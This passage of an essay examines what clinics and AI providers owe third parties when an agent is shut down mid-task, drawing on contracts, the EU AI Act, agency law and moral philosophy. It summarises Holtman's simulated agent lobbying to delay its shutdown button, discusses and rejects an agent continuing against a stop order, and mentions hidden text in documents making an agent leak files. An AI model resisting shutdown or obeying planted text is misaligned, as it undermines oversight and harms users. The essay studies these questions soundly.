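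Anthropic's commercial terms from the same year let either side end the contract without giving a reason, but Anthropic had to give 30 days' notice. Anthropic could suspend the service much faster in some cases, such as when the law prohibited it from continuing, and the terms excluded its liability for the customer's resulting losses. So a clinic that read its contract knew that a suspension might come quickly and that it would bear the losses itself. Its patients were not parties to the terms and had no reason to read them.

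This "contract only" version of disclosure does not warn the patient, but it gives the clinic less excuse for not keeping its own list of open requests.

### What developers say about half-finished tasks

OpenAI considered interrupted tasks in its 2023 white paper, which proposed the fallback script for the half-arranged meeting. It recognised that fallbacks get harder to design as tasks get longer, and that some might need a second agent to carry them out. It left open whether users should approve an agent's action only if it comes with a fallback.

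The same paper describes a case in which staff cannot take over. Suppose a company's loan-approval chatbot fails on 1% of applications, and a few employees handle those. If every chatbot fails at once, the employees cannot keep up and lending stops.

A clinic could have the same problem. If it has 300 open requests and the agent normally fails on 1% of them, a receptionist who needs five minutes per booking can handle the failures in 15 minutes. If someone stops the agent, the same receptionist has 25 hours of work. A receptionist can easily book one patient, as the examples so far have assumed, but probably can't book all 300 by Friday. Texting all of them would still be easy. A sudden stop therefore makes the duty to complete much harder to perform but hardly affects the duty to warn.

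OpenAI also said that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes. It did not discuss whether this includes harm caused by stopping the agent.

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. In a 2025 version, an agent's permission to work on its own should come with a time limit or something similar, after which the agent winds down its work unless someone renews the permission. A provider that does this knows in advance when the agent may have to finish, and could keep it from promising to do anything after that.

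In its 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to raise concerns before starting a task rather than abandon it partway, because an unfinished action can do more harm than finishing or never starting. Claude should also tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so they can look for help elsewhere. A patient whose agent has just stopped has the same reason to be told.

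These documents guide how an agent behaves while it is running, and neither gives the patient a legal right against anyone. Once the agent is off, the clinic or the provider must send any message, unless one of them has already arranged for it to be sent.

### An agent with no incentive to prepare

Some research on safe shutdown shows why somebody may have to require these preparations explicitly. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) tried to design agents that do not resist authorised people who want to switch them off or change their goals. His simulated agent runs a car factory and earns two points for each petrol car. When people no longer want petrol cars, they press a button, and the agent then loses two points for each petrol car and earns one for each electric car. Without a safeguard, the agent uses some of its resources to lobby people to delay pressing the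 button.

Holtman removes this incentive by giving the agent a one-off correction when people press the button:

correction = V(carry on) − V(after the press).

V(carry on) is the total the agent would have expected to earn if nobody had pressed the button, and V(after the press) is the total it expects now that someone has. For example, if those totals are 60 and 20, the correction is 40, and the agent ends up with 60 either way, so it gains nothing by delaying the press or bringing it forward.

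The correction has the awkward side effect of making the agent plan as if nobody will ever press the button. In one simulation, an outside process will destroy the factory's ability to make electric cars some time after the press. The agent could prevent this early on by giving up a single petrol car, but it doesn't, and the factory ends up producing nothing. Holtman solves the problem by adding a large penalty that applies whenever the agent would be unable to do a minimum of useful work after a press.

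A booking agent designed on the same principle would have no incentive to keep a list of open requests for the receptionist unless its designer added one, since the list is useful only if someone stops the agent. Today's agents are built on language models and do not maximise points in this way, so the simulation does not predict how they will behave. But it shows that making an agent easy to stop and making it ready to be stopped are separate design problems.

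Holtman also left open a question about people outside the system. In his example, the agent starts and subsidises a hobby club whose members enjoy building petrol engines, which the agent puts in its cars. If people press the button, the agent will probably stop paying. Holtman asked whether it then has the right to disband the club, and whether it has to prevent the members from starting another one with their own money. He suggested drawing a boundary between the agent's affairs and other people's, perhaps based on property rights.

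Property rights would settle whether the members can keep their club. They are less helpful for a member who spent $500 on tools because she expected the subsidies to continue. She still owns the tools, but they may now be useless to her. She is like the patient, who also lost something that never belonged to the clinic.

### The law on stopping an agent

Laws on shutting down AI mainly aim to ensure that somebody can do it. Under the "stop" button rule in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must also be able to come to a halt "in a safe state". An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

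The words "in a safe state" could give third parties substantial protection if courts read them broadly. A machine that stops with its arm raised over a worker is plainly not in a safe state. It is less clear whether a stopped agent is in an unsafe state when 300 patients still think it is working on their requests. Article 14 aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a patient with a suspected tumour could argue that her lost request falls within its purpose, but the exporter's storage charges almost certainly fall outside it.

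Neither of them is likely to get that far, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency triage but not ordinary appointment booking or commercial customs paperwork. Even when a system is high-risk, Article 26 requires an organisation that suspends it because it may be dangerous to inform the provider and the authorities, but does not require it to inform the people who were waiting for the system to finish a task.

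California came closer to addressing the side effects of a shutdown. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely and, when doing so, to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, and the narrower law that California adopted in 2025 has no such requirement.

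Even if SB 1047 had become law, it would not have helped the patient much. One clinic's booking system is not critical infrastructure, though the booking systems of every hospital in the state might be. A developer could also have considered the disruption a shutdown would cause and then gone ahead without warning anyone. Still, the bill's drafters evidently thought that developers should consider that disruption even when they had the right to shut a model down.

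### A Friday evening without Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 was suspended abruptly in June 2026. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June, according to *Who pulls the plug* (2026), a note by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. At 5.21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, the company received a US government order to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it was disabling Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for everyone. It disputed the government's reasons and apologised to its customers for the disruption.

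Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Access returned the next day, as Bove (2026) also reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Customers had been without the model for nineteen days.

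Nobody could have given a clinic advance notice of the order, since Anthropic had none itself. But the order did not prevent anyone from contacting patients afterwards. Anthropic announced it within hours, and a clinic that had built its booking agent on Fable 5 could have texted its patients on Friday night. To do so, the clinic would have needed to know that its agent depended on that model and to have the list of open requests stored outside the agent.

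Anthropic's other models remained available, which gave many customers a substitute. According to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026), a trade-press account that needs some caution, new requests went to an older model, Opus 4.8, while sessions already running began to fail.

If that is right, the older model was a better substitute for patients with new requests than for those with requests in progress, who needed it more. A patient who first wrote to her clinic on Saturday would have got an answer from the older model and probably noticed nothing. A patient whose request was half finished on Friday evening might have lost it after already having had time to rely on it. A provider planning for continuity should therefore pay particular attention to work in progress, even though new requests are easier to redirect.

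Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), citing Forbes, reported that subscribers who upgraded between 9 and 14 June could cancel by 20 June for a partial refund. It added that standard service agreements usually don't cover suspensions ordered by a government. A patient who never paid a subscription fee would get nothing from such a refund.

No third party is documented to have lost anything because of the suspension. The model had been available for only three days, so few outsiders could have depended on it. But the lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody was harmed. A patient whose clinic failed to call her could not know which model had been handling her request, and would probably blame the clinic.

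### The end of Cursor's access, announced and withdrawn

OpenAI gave far more notice when it decided to stop supplying its models to Cursor, a popular AI coding tool that SpaceX had bought in August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to end the contract and proposed 12 November as the last day. OpenAI did not trust SpaceX to follow OpenAI's terms of service, and the contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership.

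Here OpenAI was the provider and Cursor was its customer. The developers who used Cursor were third parties to that contract, although, unlike the exporter, they had their own agreements with Cursor. OpenAI acknowledged that the developers would be most affected and addressed them in a public announcement on the day it notified SpaceX, which left them 76 days to prepare.

That was the longest notice the contract provided for, which suggests that OpenAI could have given less. OpenAI said it chose the longer period so that developers could keep their access for as long as possible. A company can therefore fully exercise its right to stop and still consider people outside the contract. OpenAI's choice makes it harder for a provider to argue that warning outsiders is impractical, though it does not prove that OpenAI owed them the notice.

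The developers also had alternatives. Cursor said that OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5% of its users' traffic. According to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), developers could keep using the models in Cursor by connecting their own OpenAI accounts. They had less legal protection. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that Europe's rules on switching between cloud services protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those whose provider cuts them off.

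In the end OpenAI did not cut them off. On 12 November it extended the access without setting a new cutoff date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX that kept its models in Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, and added its newest ones. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) mentions stronger protections governing how SpaceX could use the models, but neither company disclosed the financial terms.

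No loss to third parties is documented here either, and since access never ended, any loss must have come from the warning. For example, a small software firm might have spent $2,000 in October moving its work to another tool. That is what a careful customer should do after a clear notice, but the money would have been wasted, while a firm that ignored the notice until the last day would have spent nothing.

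OpenAI probably owes the careful firm nothing, because it announced an intention and a "proposed" date, and nothing suggests it was insincere. But people rely on warnings too. If the clinic texts its patients on Thursday that the agent has stopped, and the agent is running again an hour later, some of them will already have booked elsewhere. The clinic should then tell them about the change too, or it may end up with two bookings for the same patient and none for someone else. Warnings should therefore be accurate and corrected quickly, but they are still worth giving, because without the 76 days of warning the firm would have had to guess when to move.

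### When an agent's authority ends

Agency law has long had to decide what an outsider may assume after a principal dismisses a human agent. Suppose a shop's buyer has ordered cloth from the same wholesaler every month for years. The shop dismisses him on Monday and tells nobody. On Tuesday he orders another $5,000 of cloth in the shop's name. His authority ended on Monday as between him and the shop, but the wholesaler can still hold the shop to the order because it reasonably believed he was still the shop's buyer, and the shop had given it grounds for that belief.

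Lawyers call this apparent authority. Under § 3.11 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, ending an agent's actual authority does not by itself end his apparent authority, which lasts until it is no longer reasonable for the third party to believe that the agent is still acting with the principal's permission. The principal has the right to dismiss the agent, but can't rely on the dismissal against people who had no reason to know of it.

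It is less certain that the rule applies to software, since present law does not treat software as an agent. Kolt, and Desai and Riedl, still draw on agency law, and Desai and Riedl's worry about principals who disown inconvenient bargains is one of the concerns behind apparent authority. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued instead that, because a program has no intentions a court could examine, the law should hold the people and companies that use it to objective standards of behaviour, such as reasonable care. Under that approach, the patient wouldn't need to show that the software was an agent. She could ask whether a reasonable clinic would have stopped it without telling her.

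If a court did apply § 3.11 by analogy, the rule would help the patient most when the agent keeps acting after its authority has ended. Suppose the clinic cancels the service on Thursday, but a queued message confirming her scan for 10 June goes out on Friday morning. She has no reason to doubt it, so she could probably hold the clinic to the booking. The rule is less useful if no message arrives, because it can make a principal answer for what an agent did after his dismissal, but not for the work he would have done if he had stayed.

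Another section of the *Restatement*, § 2.05, comes closer to what the patient needs. It can make someone liable if he knows that others believe a transaction is on his behalf and may change their plans because of it, but doesn't take reasonable steps to tell them the truth. It covers transactions that someone has claimed to make for another person, so it doesn't fit a booking the agent never made. But its reasoning resembles the railroad's duty to warn travellers about its absent watchman.

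The wholesaler knew that the shop, like any employer, could dismiss its buyer at any time, but he still did not know on Tuesday that the man had lost his job on Monday. This is a problem for a defender of discharge who argues that the specific warning gave the patient the notice that agency law requires.

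## Whether a justified stop still leaves something owed

People can do the right thing and still owe something to whoever was harmed by it. A shop that had the right to dismiss its buyer on Monday, for example, may still have to pay for the cloth he ordered on Tuesday. In arguments about stopping AI agents, people often conclude that a clinic owes the patient nothing because it had the right, or even the duty, to stop the agent. That conclusion needs a separate argument.

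Suppose that on Thursday a nurse notices the agent booking patients for the wrong scans and rightly stops it at once. Suppose also that the patient had no effective warning, so the clinic had a duty to confirm the patient's scan by Friday. The danger to other patients might have ended that duty, or the duty might remain but be outweighed by a more urgent one.

### Duties that give way

The philosopher Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, imagined promising to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and then having the chance to prevent a serious accident by not turning up. He thought he would be right to break the promise, because he also has a duty to relieve distress, and in this situation it is "more of a duty" than his duty to keep promises.

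Ross called these *prima facie* duties. If an act would keep a promise, that counts in its favour, and one must do it unless something weightier opposes it. He apologised for the name, which suggests a duty that only seems to exist at first sight. He meant that the promise really counts, even when something else outweighs it.

The promise also still matters after it is broken. Ross thought that someone who rightly breaks a promise should feel compunction, though not shame, and has a duty "to make up somehow to the promisee". If the accident had cancelled the promise, the promiser would have nothing to make up for, just as if his friend had called off the meeting.

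On this account, the nurse acted rightly, but the clinic still owes the patient something. Ross didn't say what "somehow" requires. An apology is probably enough for a missed cup of tea, but a patient who has lost four weeks could reasonably expect the clinic to look for another slot.

The source of this duty is also slightly puzzling. Ross first described duties of reparation as resting on "a previous wrongful act", but breaking this promise was not wrongful. A few pages later he traced these duties to injuring others, without requiring that anyone acted wrongly, which fits the nurse's case better.

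### The cabin, the freezer and the dock

The best-known example of a justified act that leaves a debt comes from Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*. A hiker caught in a mountain blizzard smashes the window of a locked cabin and shelters there for three days, eating the owner's food and burning the furniture to keep warm. Hardly anyone thinks he should have frozen outside, but Feinberg thought almost everyone would agree that he must pay for the food, the window and the furniture. If the hiker had infringed no right of the owner's, she might deserve sympathy or charity, but he could hardly owe her compensation.

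Feinberg borrowed the idea from Judith Jarvis Thomson, who introduced it in her lecture *Self-Defense and Rights* (1977). She described a child who will die without protein, and a neighbour who is away for the weekend and has a locked freezer full of steak. You may break in and take one, but you have to replace the steak and pay for the freezer. Thomson explained that you infringe a right whenever you do something its owner has a right that you not do, but you violate it only if you also act wrongly, so taking the steak infringes the neighbour's right without violating it.

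The Supreme Court of Minnesota had reached a similar result long before, in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (1910). On the night of 27 November 1905, the steamship *Reynolds* finished unloading at a dock in Duluth in a violent storm. No tug would come out, so the crew kept the ship tied up and replaced each rope as it wore through. The waves threw the ship against the dock, which suffered $500 of damage. The majority accepted that leaving would have been highly imprudent and that the crew had shown good seamanship. The shipowner still had to pay, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock owner's expense.

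These examples don't settle the patient's case. The hiker and the shipowner damaged someone else's property, whereas the clinic failed to do something for her. Thomson and Feinberg also start from the debt, which they expect everyone to accept, and infer that there must have been a right. People dispute whether the clinic has a debt at all, so the cabin example can't prove that it does. The example does show that being right to stop doesn't by itself mean the clinic owes nothing.

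### Rights with exceptions built in

A defender of discharge can reject the whole picture of duties that survive and lose. Shafer-Landau, in *Specifying Absolute Rights*, begins with four claims about the cabin that cannot all be true:

1. The owner has an exclusive right to use the cabin.
2. So everyone else has a duty not to use it without her permission.
3. So nobody else may use it without her permission.
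4. But the hiker may.

He gives up the first, holding that the owner's right never applied against people who would otherwise freeze to death. Philosophers call this view specificationism, because a full specification of the right includes its exceptions. It rules out duties that one may ignore. On Shafer-Landau's account, having a full duty not to do something just means that one must not do it.

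Thomson objected that rights with built-in exceptions explain nothing. We must already know when breaking in is permissible to write the exceptions, so the right can't explain why it is permissible. Feinberg added that nobody has written out the complete list of exceptions to any right. Shafer-Landau answers that everyone has to weigh the hiker's life against the owner's property. Thomson does this when she decides whether an infringement is justified, while he does it when he decides what the right contains. He also thinks we can know that the owner's right does not cover this case without having the complete list.

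Specificationism looks even stronger for promises than it does in the cabin case. If the clinic's message says, "We will confirm your scan by Friday unless we stop the agent," nobody has to work out the exception afterwards. The clinic keeps its word when the nurse stops the agent, just as the freight company could argue that it kept its promise about the customs papers. The clinic may regret the patient's bad luck, but on this view it has no outweighed duty to make up for.

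Shafer-Landau also attacks the inference from a debt to an infringed right, since either can occur without the other. If you fill your car at a petrol station, you owe the owner money, though you have infringed none of his rights. If you run across a neighbour's lawn to save a drowning child, then on Thomson's theory you infringe the neighbour's right, but you surely owe him nothing. Thomson did not think that every justified harm creates a debt either. She supposed that a driver who turns a runaway trolley towards one person to save five would not have to compensate that person's heirs.

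### What the exception covers

The argument works for the confirmation. Thomson could accept it, because a patient who understood the condition never had a right to an unconditional confirmation that the clinic could infringe.

The exception "unless we stop the agent" does not excuse the missing warning. It limits the promise to confirm the scan. If the clinic also has a duty to tell the patient when it stops the agent, the same exception cannot apply to that duty, which arises only when there is a stop and would then require nothing. A specificationist who wants to excuse the silence therefore has to find a different exception and defend it separately.

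Some exceptions would be reasonable. The fault that led the nurse to stop the agent might also have scrambled the patients' telephone numbers, in which case the clinic could wait to call until it recovered them. But inconvenience is a poor reason for an exception when a text message costs a cent and the patient may lose weeks.

The specificationist has a further problem if the exception appears only in the contract between the clinic and the provider. The exceptions to the cabin owner's right come from moral argument about what people in danger may do, not from a contract. The patient may well have to accept an exception for stops that protect other patients from harm, because protecting them is a good reason to stop, regardless of who writes the exception down. But the provider's agreement to an exception for stops "at any time, for any reason" does not give the patient a reason to accept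 it.

Shafer-Landau describes specificationism as a theory about the structure of rights, which leaves open what anyone has a right to. He accepts that the hiker very likely owes the cabin owner compensation, though he explains the debt without appealing to an infringed right. A specificationist could likewise say that the patient has a right that the clinic either confirm her scan or tell her in time to book another. Specificationism alone therefore doesn't show that the clinic owes nothing.

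### Does the reason for stopping matter?

A termination clause that allows a stop "for any reason" treats all reasons alike. The patient would lose the same four weeks whether the nurse stopped the agent because it was making dangerous mistakes, the clinic stopped it to save a $1,000 monthly fee, or the provider stopped it under a government order.

For Ross, the reason for the stop matters if the clinic had an unconditional duty to confirm the scan. He imagined a promise that would bring one person 1,000 units of good if kept and someone else 1,001 if broken. He thought only a much greater difference would justify breaking it. Preventing dangerous scans could easily meet that standard, but saving $1,000 while dozens of patients lose their places probably would not. In the second case the clinic has broken its promise without justification, so it clearly has to repair the loss.

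The government's order is more like the storm in Duluth. The Supreme Court of Minnesota thought that the shipowner would have owed nothing if the ropes had broken without negligence and the waves had carried the ship into another dock. The owner had to pay because the crew chose to hold the ship where it was. A provider that cuts off the agent because the law requires it makes no such choice. But the order excuses the clinic only from what it can no longer do, and it can still call the patient.

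Legal scholars disagree about whether someone who harms another for a good reason owes compensation. Christie (2006), in *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co*, argues that someone who destroys property to save a human life owes none. He thinks philosophers have read far too much into Vincent, in which one piece of property was damaged to save another and nothing suggested that the crew was in danger. He also denies that a private person may destroy another's property to save his own, even if he is willing to pay. Christie does not discuss unfinished tasks, but if his view is extended to them, the clinic would owe nothing for a stop that saved lives, and would have no right to stop for its own profit even if it offered compensation.

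It can also matter where the danger came from. Suppose the exporter's customs papers contain hidden text that makes the agent send out other customers' files, and the freight company stops the agent. If the exporter planted the text, he can hardly complain about his missed deadline. Thomson thought that if you have to kill someone who threatens your life through no fault of their own, you owe compensation, since you take their life to save yours. That suggests the exporter might still have a claim if one of his suppliers planted the text and he passed it on in good faith. However, the Minnesota judges expressly distinguished the dock from cases where the plaintiff's own property causes the danger, so he could not rely on *Vincent*.

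If reasons matter this much, companies will be tempted to give whichever one looks best. A provider that is losing money on an agent can usually find some fault in it too, and a patient has little chance of proving which reason was decisive, as the patients who doubted Amgen's motives discovered. This is a good argument for keeping the duty to warn independent of why the agent was stopped. The patient needs the same call on all three Thursdays, and whether the clinic should also pay for her loss can be decided after someone has examined the records.

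### Who should bear the loss

After the clinic has stopped the agent and told everyone, some losses will remain, such as the patient's lost slot. Whoever ordered the stop, whoever profits from the agent's work, or the patient could bear them.

Charging the person who ordered the stop makes sense if that person gained from it, as the shipowner did. It makes little sense for the nurse, who was protecting other people's patients from software that wasn't hers. Her employer and the provider are better candidates, partly because they earn something from every task the agent completes and can spread the cost of failures across those tasks. This argument holds even if nobody did anything wrong. But Christie rejects the idea that everyone who benefits from damage in an emergency must pay for it, and the clearest example is the patients the nurse protected, whom nobody would charge.

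If the government ordered the stop for the public's sake, there may be a case for the public to compensate the patient, but *Vincent* doesn't establish it. The majority remarked that "compensation must be made" when public necessity requires the taking of private property, and an order to disable a model takes nothing that belonged to the patient.

The two dissenting judges in *Vincent* made the best case for leaving the loss with whoever suffers it. They argued that someone who builds a dock and contracts with ships to use it "takes the risk" that a storm will trap one there. A warned exporter is in a similar position. If he chose the agent's $100 filing over a more expensive one that included compensation, he already got a lower price in return for bearing the risk. The patient is less like the dock owner, who could include the cost of storm damage in his charges. She probably paid the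 same for her scan as she would have if a receptionist had booked it.

So a third party who had a clear warning and a real alternative should normally bear the loss caused by the stop itself. She should not bear any extra loss caused by silence, since the warning gave her no way to avoid it. If she had no effective warning, the clinic is the better candidate to pay, and it can dispute reimbursement with the provider.

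### Will people hesitate to press the button?

Making a clinic pay when it stops an agent could lead it to keep a faulty one running. Suppose the nurse thinks there is a 10% chance that the fault is serious. If it is, leaving the agent on until Monday will do $100,000 of harm, so the expected harm of leaving it on is $10,000. Stopping it will cost the waiting patients a total of $6,000, so she should stop it.

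Letting a faulty agent run may still cost the clinic less than stopping it. People know at once when an interruption disrupts their lives, but someone who had the wrong scan may never find out why. Suppose the clinic therefore expects to pay for only half the harm a faulty agent does, or $5,000 on average.

| What the clinic pays for interruptions | Cost to the clinic of stopping | Cost to the clinic of carrying on | Cheaper for the clinic |
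|---|---|---|---|
| The patients' whole loss | $6,000 | $5,000 | Carrying on |
| Nothing | $0 | $5,000 | Stopping |
| The whole loss, after a handover that cuts it to $2,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 | Stopping |
| Nothing at the time, because a common fund pays | $0 | $5,000 | Stopping |

The first row shows the deterrence argument, which is serious, especially for an individual who has to decide quickly at night and expects her manager to ask what the decision cost. But the problem arises because the clinic pays for all the harm to patients from stopping the agent and not for all the harm from letting a faulty agent carry on. If it had to pay for both, carrying on would cost it $10,000, and it would stop the agent even though it would then have to pay the patients in full.

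The argument also doesn't support paying nothing after every stop. A clinic that owes nothing will switch off a working agent to save its $1,000 fee, even if the waiting patients lose $6,000. Some stops are wasteful, and it would be good to discourage them.

Each clinic could pay a small charge for every task into a common fund, which would compensate patients whenever someone stopped an agent. The nurse could then stop an agent at no extra cost to her employer. But the clinic would also have no reason to avoid stops that were careless or made only for profit. The fund could discourage some of these by reclaiming its money from any clinic that stopped an agent without telling anyone, because it is much easier to check whether a clinic told anyone than why it stopped the agent.

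Insurance works similarly, but if the premium rises after each claim, some of the deterrent returns. An insurer could avoid this by ignoring safety stops when it sets the premium. It could also refuse to cover a clinic that keeps no list of open requests. Both arrangements would have trouble covering the claims if a provider or a government stopped every agent at once. A fund that can pay a few dozen patients a month could not pay the $15 million that 30,000 patients might claim after a single evening.

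Handover plans avoid this problem because they reduce the loss instead of moving it. A clinic that copies its open requests to a separate system each hour, marks the urgent ones and has a message ready can stop its agent with far less harm, and the nurse has less reason to hesitate. The plan has to exist before Thursday, so the best time to require it is when the clinic starts to use the agent. It won't recover the patient's lost slot, and someone still has to pay for that kind of loss or the patient has to bear it.

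### Why the agent may not carry on

If the clinic still has a duty to the patient after the agent is stopped, one might think the agent should be able to finish her booking first, since she is still relying on it.

But an outweighed duty still gives way, even when it leaves something owed. The cabin owner's right survives the break-in and entitles her to a new window, but it didn't require the hiker to stay outside. Ross's friend has a claim to some kind of amends, but he cannot insist that Ross leave the accident victims to come to tea. Similarly, the patient has a claim against the clinic and perhaps the provider. They can meet it by telling her about the stop, by having a receptionist book the scan, or by paying for another one. None of this requires the agent to keep running, and if it has been booking the wrong scans, finishing the task might make things worse for her.

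*Ploof v. Putnam*, a case that the Minnesota judges discussed, seems to support the agent. A family caught in a storm on Lake Champlain tied their boat to a private dock. The owner's employee untied it, the storm drove it ashore, and the owner was liable. So an owner sometimes may not end someone else's use of his property. Switching off an agent that monitors dialysis patients might be a modern equivalent, since doing so without warning could kill someone. That is a strong reason for the hospital to put a nurse at the bedside first. The risk limits how people may stop the agent, but it doesn't transfer the decision to the software.

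The hardest case is when the clinic will predictably neglect its duty. Suppose the agent's records show that nobody called the patients after the last two stops. If the agent obeys, this patient will probably hear nothing either. She will have a justified complaint, but letting the agent continue would be a poor remedy. Almost every useful task has somebody waiting for the result, so an agent allowed to continue whenever it judged that people would let a third party down could nearly always find a reason to do so. Its judgement is also least reliable when it is malfunctioning, which is when people most need to stop it.

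The agent can still help her without resisting. Before or during an authorised shutdown, it can report that 300 requests are open and four are urgent. The clinic and the provider can also prepare a last message, like the one OpenAI suggested for the half-arranged meeting, and have a separate, very simple program send it in case the agent has gone wrong. The nurse can then press the button without first having to choose between the patients in danger and the patient expecting a call.
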